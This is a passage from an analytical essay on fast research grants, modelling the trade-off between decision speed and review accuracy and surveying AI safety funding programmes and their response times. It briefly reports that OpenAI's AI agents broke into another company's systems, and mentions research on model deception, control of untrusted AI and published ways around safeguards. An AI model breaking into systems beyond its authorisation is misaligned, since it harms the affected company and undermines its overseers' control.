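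In the model, losing applicants has the same effect as a higher λ. If research loses value at a rate of 0.01 a month and 3 per cent of applicants give up their projects each month, the combined rate is about 0.04. The fast review is then worth 0.49*B* and the careful one 0.44*B*, even though the research itself is not urgent. The gap is wider if the best applicants leave first because they have the most other offers. It is narrower if applicants leave for equally useful work, or if the funder can give the money to someone just as good.

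The formula also leaves out who gets the money, so a funder could score well on *p* by always choosing people its reviewers already know. Holmes and Rubin object to fast funding on grounds of fairness, and they also doubt that it would make science more creative or efficient if most funders adopted it.

### A small grant first, then a careful look

A funder can also make a small grant quickly and review the project carefully before paying for the rest. Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2014), in *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation*, explain the advantage using the example of an investment that costs $110. It has a 1 per cent chance of being worth $10,000 and is otherwise worth nothing, so an investor would lose $10 on average.

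Now suppose the investor can run a test first. One project in ten passes, and those that pass have a 10 per cent chance of success. If the investor puts in the $110 only when a project passes, the expected gain is $890 per project that passes, or $89 per project tested. Testing a project is therefore worthwhile if the test costs less than $89.

Early tests are useful because even experienced investors predict returns poorly. Kerr and colleagues obtained the scores that partners at a successful venture capital firm had given companies when it first invested in them. The correlation between those scores and the eventual returns was only 0.1. The data cover only companies the firm chose to back, so the partners may have been much better at rejecting hopeless companies than at ranking the ones they backed.

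Suppose a research funder has ten projects that each need $200,000, and five of them are good. The funder could pay for all ten in full, or give each one $40,000 and decide later whether to provide the remaining $160,000. In the second row of the table, early results help reviewers continue 90 per cent of the good projects and only 20 per cent of the bad ones. In the third row, early results are uninformative, so reviewers continue half of the good projects and half of the bad ones.

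| Approach | Total cost | Good projects completed, on average | Cost per good project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full grants at once | $2 million | 5 | $400,000 |
| Small grants, then an informative review | $1.28 million | 4.5 | $284,000 |
| Small grants, then an uninformative review | $1.2 million | 2.5 | $480,000 |

Splitting the grant saves money only if the first stage reveals something about the project. Splitting grants could therefore lead a funder to favour work that gives quick results. Ewens, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2018) found in *Cost of Experimentation and the Evolution of Venture Capital* that as venture capitalists made more small investments that they were prepared to abandon, a smaller share of innovation was in complex technologies, where early experiments cost more and reveal less.

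The second decision also has to come before the first grant runs out, or the team has to stop work and wait. A small first grant limits the harm only if the dangerous part of the work comes later. It gives a funder time to check a drug study before any patient takes the drug, but it doesn't help if the first $40,000 pays for publishing a dangerous method.

The US government's Small Business Innovation Research programme awards grants in stages. Firms compete for a first award, usually about $150,000, and the winners can apply nine months later for $1 million. In *Financing Innovation*, Howell (2017) compared firms ranked just above and just below the cut-off in the Department of Energy's part of the programme, and found that the first award roughly doubled a firm's chance of raising venture capital.

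The larger second award had almost no measurable effect. NBER's *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, Howell's summary of this and later research, attributes this to who applied. Almost 40 per cent of first-stage winners did not apply for it, and they were disproportionately firms that had raised venture capital. The rules excluded firms that had changed their business strategy or were mostly owned by investors. A funder that wants its best recipients to return should therefore let them change their plans between stages. This evidence comes from companies developing products, so the size of the effects may be very different for scientists.

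Another design uses the slow review to check the people who make the quick grants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF’s Speculation Grants Program* describes a system in which selected people each have a budget for quick grants, which a slower evaluation later raises or lowers. The entrepreneur Jaan Tallinn provides most of the money. For its 2026 round, the fund guaranteed consideration in the slower review only to applicants who had won a quick grant. This saves reviewers' time, but an applicant overlooked at the first stage could miss out on both the quick grant and the slower review.

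### Seven conditions for rapid grants

The model and the COVID-19 record suggest that rapid grants work best under seven conditions.

1. Waiting is costly. In the basic example, the fast review wins only if a project loses more than about 2.4 per cent of its value each month, whether because the research becomes less useful or because the applicant gives up.

2. Able people are ready to start and lack only money. Fast Grants ensured this through its entry conditions. A quick decision saves much less time if the recipient then spends six months hiring. Recipients must also really need the money. Howell found stronger effects for firms that were short of it, while NBER reports that awards to larger, frequent winners seemed to displace private investment.

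3. A brief look separates good projects from bad ones nearly as well as a long one. At a λ of 0.05, the slow review would beat the fast one if 73 per cent of its picks were good, instead of 60. Studies of short applications suggest that the gap is often small, but mostly among established academics. The founders of Fast Grants also had an easier task than most funders. In the a16z retrospective, they write that they picked "the most obvious bets" and claim no special cleverness in finding them.

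4. A bad grant does little harm beyond its cost. Paying a laboratory to sequence more virus samples carries less risk than paying for a drug trial. A funder can handle a mixture by deciding quickly on the safe proposals and sending the risky ones to specialists.

5. Institutions already handle ethics, payroll and accounts. Universities did this for Fast Grants, although slow ethics boards held up many of its American drug trials. People without a university or employer may need a fiscal sponsor, a registered charity that receives and administers money for a project with no legal entity of its own.

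6. Trusted reviewers are available. Fast Grants found 20 within days. Its donors also had to trust the founders, and according to a16z several individuals gave more than $1 million each without ever speaking to them. Relatively few organisations contributed, which the founders put down to the project seeming "a bit weird".

7. Later funders can continue what works. The value *B* often depends on someone paying for the next stage. a16z reports that a Stanford project on a drug against enteroviruses, another family of viruses, raised more money after its Fast Grant, and that research on long COVID led to a clinical trial. Without such funders, a rapid grant may pay for a promising first result that nobody follows up.

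A funder can create some of these conditions by paying a fiscal sponsor, training reviewers and setting aside money for second grants. But it cannot make research urgent, and in a field with few experienced researchers, training more would take years.

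## What fast funding programmes in AI safety have done

Since 2022, donors have started at least half a dozen programmes that offer AI safety researchers a short application form and an answer within days or weeks. The smallest grants paid a few hundred dollars for computing time, and the largest could reach $2 million. Several programmes publicly set themselves a deadline, but records of which ones met it are patchy. The best figures come from an older fund that got slower as it became more popular.

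### The FTX Future Fund

The FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022 with money from the founders of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange. It funded AI safety research and other work meant to protect humanity's long-term future. Its open call received about 1,700 applications. In the forum thread *Will FTX Fund publish results from their first round*, Nick Beckstead, who ran the fund, replied that the team was still finishing about 30 of the more complicated ones. By then it had decided more than 98 per cent.

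One unsuccessful applicant still praised the programme for its quick decisions and lack of red tape, and hoped the programme would influence other funders as Fast Grants had influenced it. The fund did not plan to publish the applications, so outsiders could not see what it had turned down.

The Future Fund also tried regranting on a large scale. A commenter on Bergal's *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (2023) had heard that 100 to 200 people could make or recommend grants with the Future Fund's money. That was only a rumour, but it suggests that the Future Fund had little trouble finding people willing to do this part-time.

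FTX filed for bankruptcy in November 2022, nine months after the fund opened. The fund's staff had resigned the day before, warning that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of the grants it had promised. Some researchers therefore had grants approved quickly but received no money. Recipients who had been paid could also lose the money. Effective Ventures, a charity, later agreed to repay the FTX donations it had received in 2022.

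The collapse is not an argument against quick decisions, because a slow funder with the same backers would have failed too. But it shows why it matters how quickly a funder pays, as well as how quickly it decides. Fast Grants usually paid within a week of deciding, and it had many donors, so the failure of one would not have stopped the programme.

AI safety funding may still depend too heavily on one source of wealth. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that large donors such as Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, have much of their money in AI. Chen, who founded Manifund, asked several people how likely the leading AI companies were to lose, say, 80 per cent of their value within two years. One of them would have guessed more than 10 per cent. Such a crash would probably mean AI was advancing more slowly, so the lost grants might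 matter less.

### How the Long-Term Future Fund fell behind

The Long-Term Future Fund started in 2017, before Fast Grants, as part of EA Funds. EA Funds pools donations from supporters of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. The Long-Term Future Fund made small grants to individuals and new organisations, increasingly for work on AI. According to EA Funds, it made more than 820 grants totalling just under $35 million, an average of about $42,000.

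Asya Bergal, who became chair of the Long-Term Future Fund in 2021, replaced its three fixed rounds a year with rolling applications. Applicants no longer had to wait for the next round, which can take much longer than the review, as it did at ACX Grants. Bergal thought the change let the fund consider good projects that other funders never saw.

It also brought in far more applications. In 2020 the fund received 211 applications and made 34 grants, worth about $1.3 million. In the year to March 2023 it received 878 applications and made 263 grants, worth about $9.1 million. A separate report on the fund's grants (Bergal, 2023) gives an average of 35 applications a month in late 2021, 69 in 2022 and 90 in early 2023.

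The fund promised on its website to answer applicants within eight weeks, and typically within four. From January 2022 to April 2023, the median response time was 29 days, close to the typical time it promised. But the mean over the fund's whole history was 54 days, and some people waited far longer. A few long waits can produce this gap, since the mean would be 54 days if nine in ten applicants heard after 29 days and the tenth after about nine months.

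Critics on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that actual waits might be longer than reported, because response times leave out applications that are still pending. One suggested looking only at applications at least three months old and publishing the share still unanswered, along with the times by which 20, 50, 80 and 95 per cent had received an answer. Any rapid funder could report its speed this way, which would show the long waits that a median alone leaves out.

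Bergal blamed the delays mainly on part-time staff. EA Funds had only one full-time employee, and the fund's managers generally worked 3 to 10 hours a week around other jobs. They could set aside a busy fortnight for a fixed round, but rolling applications meant each manager had to track many separate deadlines all year.

The fund asked its managers for five hours a week. If five managers each gave that much time, they would have had about 108 hours a month between them. That would have allowed six hours per application in 2020, when the fund received about 18 a month, but only 72 minutes when applications rose to 90 a month.

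One of the fund's managers reported that obvious rejections made up less than a tenth of a recent month's applications. Reviewers at Fast Grants got through applications in minutes, but they were mostly judging established scientists in a single field. The fund's managers saw individuals with little track record, whose plans ranged from research to policy.

The fund struggled to hire managers. It offered about $60 an hour, but one manager said pay was not the main obstacle, because the people the fund wanted thought their other work was more important. Lowering its hiring standards didn't help much. When Bergal was unsure of a new manager's judgement, she felt she had to read the whole application herself, and everyone was already waiting for her.

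The collapse of FTX made all of this harder. More people applied because other money had disappeared, and each decision mattered more. One manager also sat on the board of Effective Ventures, which housed the fund, and was overwhelmed by the aftermath. The fund raised its standards at the end of 2022 as money became scarcer. Bergal estimated that under the new standard it would have turned down 28 per cent of the grants it had made earlier that year.

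Lack of time also affected who got money. A former manager, commenting on Bergal's post, wrote that managers relied heavily on their own networks and on other people's impressions, so applicants they already knew were much more likely to get funded. New organisations with large budgets took longest to evaluate, so the managers tended to fund individuals. Sceptics had suspected something similar of Fast Grants.

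Other funders in the field were not obviously faster. A manager answering readers' questions for the Long-Term Future Fund (2023) expected most of the fund's grantees would either wait many months for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the field's largest funder, or quickly hear that it had no time to look at them. A fundraiser for ordinary charities guessed that those charities' funders took three to six months on average, which would make the fund's 29 days very good.

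Bergal saved the fund time by no longer requiring detailed public reports on its grants. The fund also did not disclose grants that made up 11 per cent of the money it recommended between January 2022 and April 2023. Bergal thought making more good grants was worth the loss of information, but that loss made it harder for outsiders to judge the fund's results.

The grants Bergal considered great included early support for MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, and for Manifold, a betting site. Manifold was also Scott Alexander's best-known success, so two small funders can both claim it, much as Fast Grants and NIH could both claim the same paper. Like the founders of Fast Grants, Bergal chose these examples knowing how the projects had turned out.

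### Lightspeed Grants

In 2023, Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the forum LessWrong, created a programme called Lightspeed Grants. It offered quick decisions on urgent requests and planned to announce the main grants on 6 August.

One applicant who needed a fast answer got it within a week but was still waiting for the money two months later. The organisers also missed the date for the main grants. They had sent most of the rejections on time, so most of the people left waiting had a good chance of success.

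The delay came mostly from the donors. After the evaluators finished, the donors still had to decide how much to give and whose recommendations to follow. The organisers had allowed about a week for this but later expected it to take three, partly because Tallinn was busy with other last-minute opportunities. Even without this, administrative mistakes, which the organisers attributed to the number of applications, would have caused a delay of about four days. Fast Grants had avoided waiting for donors by raising its money before it opened and leaving the final decision to Cowen.

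The applicant argued that reliability mattered more than speed. A researcher who knows a decision will take three months can save up or keep a job until then, but one who expects an answer in August may have resigned by the time it fails to arrive. The organisers offered to advance money to people who needed it and to tell applicants roughly how likely they were to succeed, which for some was above 95 per cent. The applicant also suggested bridging loans, which would let someone start work after a decision but before the paperwork was complete.

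### OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants

OpenAI took its programme's name from Fast Grants but changed most of the terms. In December 2023, OpenAI and Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, offered $10 million for research on controlling AI systems more capable than people. OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants* set out grants of $100,000 to $2 million for academic laboratories, non-profits and individual researchers. Graduate students could apply for a one-year fellowship worth $150,000, half for living costs and half for computing and research.

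OpenAI promised a reply within four weeks of the closing date. Northwestern University's *OpenAI*, a notice to its researchers, gives that date as 18 February 2024, so decisions were due by 17 March. Under that promise, only people who applied at the last minute could count on a reply within four weeks, and someone who applied in mid-December could have waited three months.

OpenAI also required no experience of alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, and particularly wanted newcomers, whereas Fast Grants accepted only scientists who had already started relevant work. Recruiting newcomers made sense in a young field that needed more researchers, but it meant that reviewers often had to predict whether applicants with no alignment experience would be good at it.

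OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team in May 2024, two months after the grant decisions were due. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had both contributed to the announcement of the grants, left the company at around the same time. A student who began a fellowship that spring would have finished it after the team that chose the research topics was gone, and would have had to find other people at OpenAI with a stake in the results. A one-off programme run by a company team is more vulnerable to this kind of disruption than a grant from a permanent funder.

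Funders still make similar offers. In autumn 2026, the Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* invited proposals on how countries other than the United States and China could make AI safer. Astralis planned to give about $10 million, mostly in grants of $100,000 to $2 million, and said the first application should take less than an hour. It expected to reply within four weeks and reach a final decision within eight. Applications closed on 23 October, so the last decisions are due by 18 December. Unlike OpenAI, Astralis assessed applications as they arrived, which gave people a reason to apply early.

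### What replaced the Long-Term Future Fund

People had talked about replacing the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) since at least early 2022. Its managers decided to close it in 2026. In the fund's *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, its last leader, Caleb Parikh, explains that he and the other managers had other work they thought more valuable, and that more funders were now making the same kind of grants.

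Parikh also describes a cause of delay that Bergal had not emphasised and that more reviewers would not have solved. Many of the grants that excited him most were legally awkward for the Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity that by then housed the fund. They went to individuals or companies instead of charities, for example, or paid for work close to political advocacy. Such grants took up a disproportionate amount of time, and he found himself avoiding proposals that would be hard for the charity to handle.

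EA Funds announced the Transformative AI Fund as a successor on the same day. Its full-time head, Lowe Lundin, previously ran AI grantmaking at Astralis. The fund was also hiring a full-time officer who would spend more than 80 per cent of their time on grants. Applications are always open. EA Funds expects most grants to be below $150,000 and very few to exceed $300,000. The fund started with about $1 million, most of it left over from the old fund.

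This most directly tackles the problem that Bergal described. But Parikh doubts that full-time grantmakers make the best choices, because they spend little time doing research or building organisations and can lose touch with both. He had preferred to rely on people who did such work most of the week. Full-time staff are likely to answer sooner and more reliably, while part-time experts may be better at spotting an odd but important idea. A fund could use both, with full-time staff handling applications and deadlines and asking working researchers for opinions, much as Fast Grants combined a small staff with volunteer reviewers.

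EA Funds has not promised a turnaround time, saying it would not publish numbers until it could stand behind them. It warned that replies would be slower in the first few months and promised a quarterly report with response times before the end of 2026. This caution is sensible given the old fund's experience with its eight-week promise, but it makes planning hard for applicants in a hurry.

Readers may learn much less from the reports about the quality of the grants. EA Funds expects most grants to achieve little and a few large successes to justify the rest. If one grant in 50 is such a success, a fund that makes 40 grants has a 45 per cent chance of having none, even if its judgement is excellent. Giving What We Can, which advises donors, said in *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* that it could not rely on its evaluation of the old fund to judge the new one because the team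 and scope had changed.

About three-quarters of the old fund's remaining $3.7 million was to go to its existing applicants and other projects, mainly through Lightcone Commons, a platform that Oliver Habryka, one of the fund's managers, had just started. The platform uses the same method as Lightspeed Grants. Evaluators rank projects, and each donor chooses which evaluators to follow and how closely. When two donors want the same project, they share its cost in proportion to how much each is giving away that round. For a $400,000 project, a donor giving $6 million would pay $300,000 and one giving $2 million would pay $100,000.

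The Long-Term Future Fund expected Lightcone Commons' first round to distribute $15 million to $25 million, with further rounds about every three months. Lightcone Commons' *The commons without the tragedy* announces that the first round's grants are decided. Donors can join or leave the platform at any time and don't have to commit anything in advance. That should attract more donors, but it also means nobody can confirm a grant until the donors decide how much to give, which is the step that delayed Lightspeed Grants.

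A reader of the closing announcement pointed out that many winners would probably be friends or former colleagues of the people choosing them. Lightcone had waived its fees on the old fund's money to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest, but the reader thought favouritism in choosing projects was the more important risk. A funder in such a small field can hardly avoid that risk altogether.

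### Small grants and individual judges

Regranting avoids most of the queue that built up at the Long-Term Future Fund. A regrantor can approve a project alone and does not have to answer every applicant. Bergal thought this made the job easier to fill, because regrantors choose when to work and which grants to make. Adam Gleave, for example, left the Long-Term Future Fund and later became a regrantor at Manifund. Bergal also expected that a fund run this way would miss some good applications from people the regrantors did not know.

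Manifund's *Where regrantors give* counts 331 grants to 201 projects from 22 regrantors, totalling $5.1 million. The average was about $15,000 per grant and $25,000 per project, as some projects received more than one grant. In the cycle that began in spring 2025, regrantors spent $2.0 million of their $2.1 million budget. Their largest grant was $200,000 to Forethought, a research group, and they also gave Lyptus Research $100,000 in bridge funding. Bridge funding suits rapid grants because an existing organisation could run out of money before a slower funder decides.

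Individual donors can set up this kind of programme almost immediately. The AI researcher Leo Gao asked Manifund for help with the logistics of small grants and launched a programme the same day. Manifund already had a way to pay people, as the Mercatus Center did when Cowen and Collison had the idea for Fast Grants. By summer 2026, Gao had made ten grants of $10,000, mostly for technical AI safety.

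People at Manifund also recommend the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, run by Jueyan Zhang, to applicants who need a quick answer. Another grantmaker's recommendation is some evidence that the fund is fast, but much weaker evidence than a record of its response times would be. The fund has also contributed to the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, so it evidently sees some value in slower review too.

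BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, makes much smaller grants. It reported 77 Rapid Grants totalling just over $50,000, an average of about $650. Most paid for access to AI models or computing power and went to people who had taken or helped to teach its courses. With a few hundred dollars, a researcher can test a model's behaviour or try to replicate someone else's experiment.

BlueDot looks for work that is already in progress, a specific cost that is holding it up and a reason to think the work matters. These conditions resemble those of Fast Grants. BlueDot also knows many of its applicants from its courses, which makes it easier to judge applications quickly, and it sometimes asks people to apply. The disadvantage is that capable people outside its community have less chance of getting a grant.

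BlueDot has since raised the maximum grant to $10,000. It aims to decide in about five working days and may call applicants who request more than $5,000. A bad choice at the maximum size costs about 15 times as much as the average earlier grant. BlueDot considered some of its less conventional grants among its most valuable, but it did not measure what would have happened without them. Careful evaluation of a grant of a few hundred dollars would probably cost more than the grant, but it becomes more worthwhile as grants grow.

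The $1 million round on grantmaking.ai in summer 2026 was an experiment in judging proposals publicly. The site offered grants of $5,000 to $50,000 for reducing existential risks from AI (human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential). It gave priority to applications that arrived by 13 July and promised final decisions by 28 July, 15 days later. According to Manifund, which handled the payments, individuals could apply without a legal entity, and winners had to post public updates every quarter.

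Three people reviewed the applications: Ryan Kidd, who runs MATS; Gavin Leech, a co-founder of the research firm Arb; and Marcus Abramovitch, a trader and donor. The organisers set aside $100,000 as regranting budgets for the readers who wrote the best comments. The remaining $900,000 was enough for 18 grants of the largest size or 180 of the smallest. Rewarding good comments is an inexpensive way to look for new grantmakers, because the funder gets some evidence of candidates' judgement before they control any money.

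A reader of the announcement that opened the round pointed out that public reviewers may follow the first few comments or be swayed by a well-known name. The reader proposed that reviewers record their opinions privately before seeing anyone else's. The organisers had considered hiding the scores but decided against it for the first round. Applicants could keep sensitive details private, but the process would be a poor fit for a proposal whose central idea is dangerous to publish.

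### The Alignment Project as a yardstick

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, took a more deliberate approach to its Alignment Project. It launched the project in July 2025 and announced the first grants about seven months later, in February 2026. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries.

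The institute assessed every application for relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use and the team's ability. It shortlisted 101 applicants and helped them improve their plans and budgets. Expert reviewers then studied the full proposals, and a board compared them and made the final decisions. The institute funded 60, which was 59 per cent of the shortlist and at most 7.5 per cent of all applicants. Most applicants were therefore rejected after writing only a short first application.

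The project had £27 million from governments, companies and charities, an average of £450,000 per grant if it spent everything on the first group. Gend's *OpenAI Funds Research*, a business blog, puts the typical range at £50,000 to £1 million. The winners include economists at Yale and MIT, physicists at Stanford, and LawZero, a non-profit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded. Most of these grants are much larger than those the rapid programmes make, and the recipients can usually wait a few months because they already have salaries.

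| Programme | Size of grants | Who decides | Reply promised | Known speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTX Future Fund open call, 2022 | Varied | Fund staff | A quick decision | All but about 30 of 1,700 decided at one count |
| Long-Term Future Fund, 2022 to 2023 | About $35,000 on average | Part-time managers | Within 8 weeks, typically 4 | Median 29 days; mean 54 over the fund's history |
| Lightspeed Grants, 2023 | Varied | Evaluators, then donors | Main grants by 6 August | Missed |
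| Superalignment Fast Grants, 2024 | $100,000 to $2 million | OpenAI | Within 4 weeks of closing | Unconfirmed |
| Manifund regranting | About $15,000 on average | Individual regrantors | No figure | Unconfirmed |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Unconfirmed | Jueyan Zhang's fund | No figure | Recommended by Manifund staff as fast |
| BlueDot Rapid Grants | About $650 on average, now up to $10,000 | BlueDot | About 5 working days | Unconfirmed |
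| grantmaking.ai, 2026 | $5,000 to $50,000 | Three reviewers | By 28 July | Unconfirmed |
| Transformative AI Fund, 2026 | Mostly below $150,000 | Full-time staff | No figure yet | First report due by the end of 2026 |
| Alignment Project, 2025 to 2026 | Typically £50,000 to £1 million | Expert reviewers and a board | Not a rapid programme | About 7 months from launch to awards |

Of the programmes that set a time limit, the Long-Term Future Fund has the fullest record. It met its limit for the typical applicant, but not for everyone. Lightspeed Grants answered some urgent requests quickly, then missed its main deadline. Both programmes lost time passing work between busy people, and Lightspeed lost more time paying out the grants. Neither case suggests that reading proposals quickly was the hardest part.

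The Alignment Project took seven months, so its review must be more accurate than a faster programme's to make up for the delay. The model of delay and error can be used to compare it with a programme that decides in one month and picks good projects half the time. If research loses 1 per cent of its value each month, the slower process does better when at least 53 per cent of its choices are good. That threshold rises to 68 per cent at a monthly loss of 5 per cent, and to 94 per cent at a monthly loss of 10 per cent. However, part of the seven months was time for people to hear about the call and write their applications, and a rapid programme with a fixed deadline needs some of that time too.

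The Alignment Project could probably have moved faster while keeping much of its process. RADx Tech also gave applicants expert help and took 35 days on average, though this required unusual effort from its reviewers. The Alignment Project's rounds are also far apart. The institute planned to open the second in summer 2026, about a year after the first.

None of the programmes' own accounts compares the results of its grants with those of a slower funder. Such a comparison would be easier in AI safety than it was during the pandemic, because funders now pass applications to one another. Lightcone Commons draws on applications to Manifund, grantmaking.ai and the Long-Term Future Fund, so two or more funders will often have judged the same proposal at different speeds. Someone could record which proposals each funder chose and check on all of them two years later, including those that nobody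 funded. The judges are not fully independent, since Habryka and other managers of the old fund also took part in the new platform's first round. The 41 applicants whom the Alignment Project shortlisted but did not fund would also be useful to follow, because the institute already has their full proposals and the reviewers' opinions of them.

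## Whether AI safety funding meets these conditions

Donors gave about $9 million for AI safety in 2017, according to 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a career guide. In 2025 Coefficient Giving alone gave over $400 million, and it planned to give more than $1 billion in 2026. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) estimates how much each of 13 funders would give that year, and the estimates add up to about $1.85 billion. That sum is somewhat too high, because some money passes through two of the funders and is counted twice, and Coefficient's figure also covers other catastrophic risks. The table shows ten of the 13.

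| Funder | Expected giving in 2026 | Main source of money | Time to a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $1 billion | Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna | Up to 3 months on its open calls |
| OpenAI Foundation | $250 million | Its stake in OpenAI | Takes no applications |
| Longview Philanthropy | $200 million | Donors it advises | No open call |
| Astralis Foundation | $100 million | More than a dozen donors | No open call |
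| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $64 million | Jaan Tallinn and Moskovitz | About 5 months for its main round |
| Lightcone Commons | $45 million | Tallinn, Moskovitz and others | About 10 weeks in its first round |
| BlueDot Impact | $11 million | Coefficient and others | 5 days on average for small grants |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | $10 million | The investor Jan Beckers | First answer within 21 days |
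| Manifund | $8 million | Many donors | Days, in some cases |
| Transformative AI Fund | $4 million | Donations | 6 to 8 weeks, longer at present |

The last four funders take applications at any time and aim to answer within two months. Together they expected to give about $33 million, less than 2 per cent of the total. The share rises to about 5 per cent if we add the Survival and Flourishing Fund's budget for quick grants and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which makes grants quickly but has no application form. Most of the field's money is therefore given out slowly, or goes to people the grantmakers approached themselves.

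### The cost of waiting

The value of a quick funding decision depends on when AI will transform the world, and forecasters disagree about that by decades. The usual argument for hurrying is that AI is advancing quickly. Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director at Coefficient, calls the pace of change unprecedented.

Suppose research is useful only if it comes before that point, and that the chance of reaching it is the same every month. A forecaster's median date then implies a monthly rate of loss, which can be used in the earlier model of delay and error. As before, the fast review takes half a month and 50 per cent of its picks are good, while the slow review takes eight months and 60 per cent of its picks are good.

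| Median forecast | Loss per month | Fast review | Slow review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years away | 2.9 per cent | 0.49*B* | 0.48*B* |
| 5 years away | 1.2 per cent | 0.50*B* | 0.55*B* |
| 20 years away | 0.3 per cent | 0.50*B* | 0.59*B* |

Even a five-year forecast does not justify the fast review by itself. But some applicants also give up during the eight-month wait, and if just one in ten does, the fast review is the better choice under that forecast.

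Some applicants have other options. Catherine Brewer, a grantmaker at Coefficient, told 80,000 Hours about two researchers who were leaving a major AI company to start an organisation. Both had other offers, and Brewer thought Coefficient would probably have lost them if it had decided more slowly. The interpretability researcher Dan Braun guesses that one independent scientist could earn at least ten times as much at an AI company. These are individual cases, and nobody has published the share of applicants who withdraw. Losing an applicant also matters less if they join a company's safety team and do useful work there.

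AI safety funders are rarely as slow as NIH, so a rapid programme can save less time. Coefficient promises decisions within three months on its calls for training programmes and events, about two and a half months longer than a two-week decision. Assuming a five-year forecast and that 2 per cent of applicants leave each month, the longer review is worth the wait if it raises the share of good projects from 50 to just over 54 per cent.

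Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, closed two calls for AI safety proposals in May 2026 and planned to decide in the summer. By 1 November it had not announced any winners, according to Manifund, though it may have told the winners privately.

Better tools could make up for part of a delay. Braun estimated that six to twelve months of progress in AI tools might make one line of research 1.5 to 2 times as fast as a year earlier. At twice the speed, a one-year project that started six months late could finish on time. Braun had first expected a speed-up of three to five times, but lowered the estimate after moving from toy models to real ones.

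Waiting therefore does enough harm to satisfy the first condition when applicants have competing offers or the work has a deadline. For other research, whether the condition is met depends on a forecast that the funder can't check, and a delay of a few weeks does little harm under any of the forecasts in the table.

### People who are ready to start

Fast Grants gave money to scientists who already had laboratories and staff. The nearest equivalents in AI safety are research groups such as Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, and Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that people cannot trust. Apollo started with eight people in 2023 and has grown to around 40, according to *Regranting in 2026*. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that OpenAI asked Redwood to help investigate after OpenAI's AI agents broke into the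 systems of another company, Hugging Face. Redwood could respond because it already had staff and money, including a Coefficient grant that Manifund puts at more than $70 million over two years.

There are also many smaller projects that lack only money. The $1 million round on grantmaking.ai drew 581 applications. Its reviewers endorsed 91, but the money covered only 33. Funding the other 58 at the round's average grant of about $30,000 would have cost less than $1.8 million, about a thousandth of what the 13 funders expected to give that year. Some of the 58 may have since found money through Lightcone Commons.

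Large projects seem harder to find. Peter Favaloro, who makes technical grants at Coefficient, wrote when it was still called Open Philanthropy that a search for missed opportunities had found surprisingly few that were excellent and ready to start. The field has grown since then, but so has the money available. *A qualitative case for LTFF filling critical ecosystem gaps*, an appeal for the Long-Term Future Fund, estimated that $1 million pays for about ten years of one person's work. At that rate, $1.85 billion would support 18,500 people for a year. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, says the training programme MATS takes around 100 people at a time.

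Many applicants are still training or changing careers. BlueDot gives up to $200,000 to people who want to move into AI safety or biosecurity full-time, and decides in 12 days on average. The largest of these grants are about the size of the average Fast Grant, but someone changing careers may have to serve out a notice period, learn the subject and find collaborators before starting work. A quick decision still helps, since few people will resign before they know they have the money.

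The second condition holds for existing groups and for small experiments by people already doing the work, but not for most newcomers, who need time and supervision as well as money.

### Judging research in a few minutes

In April 2020 reviewers knew that a cheap test or an effective drug would be useful, but AI safety researchers often disagree about whether a project would help even if it succeeded. *My grantmaking strategy for surviving superintelligence* describes one funder's policy of supporting technical work only if it is ambitious enough that it might apply to AI far more capable than people. Braun also values ambitious theory highly, but encourages narrower work too, especially by new researchers. One funder could therefore consider a careful test of today's models an excellent project while another considers it nearly worthless.

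Coefficient's technical grants have drawn a similar complaint. *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving* (Mendel, 2025) is an insider's account of this grantmaking. One reader replied that most grantmakers there do not understand the hardest parts of the alignment problem well enough to fund the work that experts on those parts consider promising. The reader had sent Coefficient a list of about ten preferred candidates for grantmaking roles, so the complaint was partly an argument for hiring people who shared the reader's views.

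A longer review would not settle such disagreements. Results are slow to appear, and if a project aims to prevent a disaster and none occurs, nobody can tell whether the project made the difference. In the NIH experiment, too, reviewers agreed much less about how important the research was than about the researchers. If careful reviewers judge importance nearly as unreliably as quick ones, a funder loses little by deciding quickly. AI safety may therefore meet the third condition, which concerns the gap in reliability between careful and quick review, for the discouraging reason that both are unreliable.

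Extra time is more useful for learning about people. 80,000 Hours gives the example, based on several real cases, of an applicant whose last project collapsed because they screamed at subordinates, but who has since taken anger management training and seems to get on with a new team. A form that takes half an hour to fill in would not reveal this, so a grantmaker would have to speak to former colleagues. That is worth doing if the applicant plans to hire ten people, but hardly worth it if they only want $2,000 for computing time.

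Funders can also avoid some predictions by paying for work after it is done. The Corrigibility Research Fund supports research on keeping AI systems willing to accept correction from people. By the end of September 2026, it had paid $75,000 in prizes for existing work and $132,000 in grants to eight of more than 100 applicants. A finished paper is easier to judge than a plan, but only people with another income can work for months in the hope of a prize.

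Quick review seems good enough for small experiments. When choosing research directions, a funder can guard against bad choices better by giving several judges who disagree money to grant than by asking one judge to think for longer.

### What a bad grant could do

A bad AI safety grant could speed up the development of dangerous AI, since a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may also make it a better product. A grant could also help criminals if it leads to a published way around a model's safeguards, or damage the field's reputation, which matters most when legislators are deciding whom to listen to.

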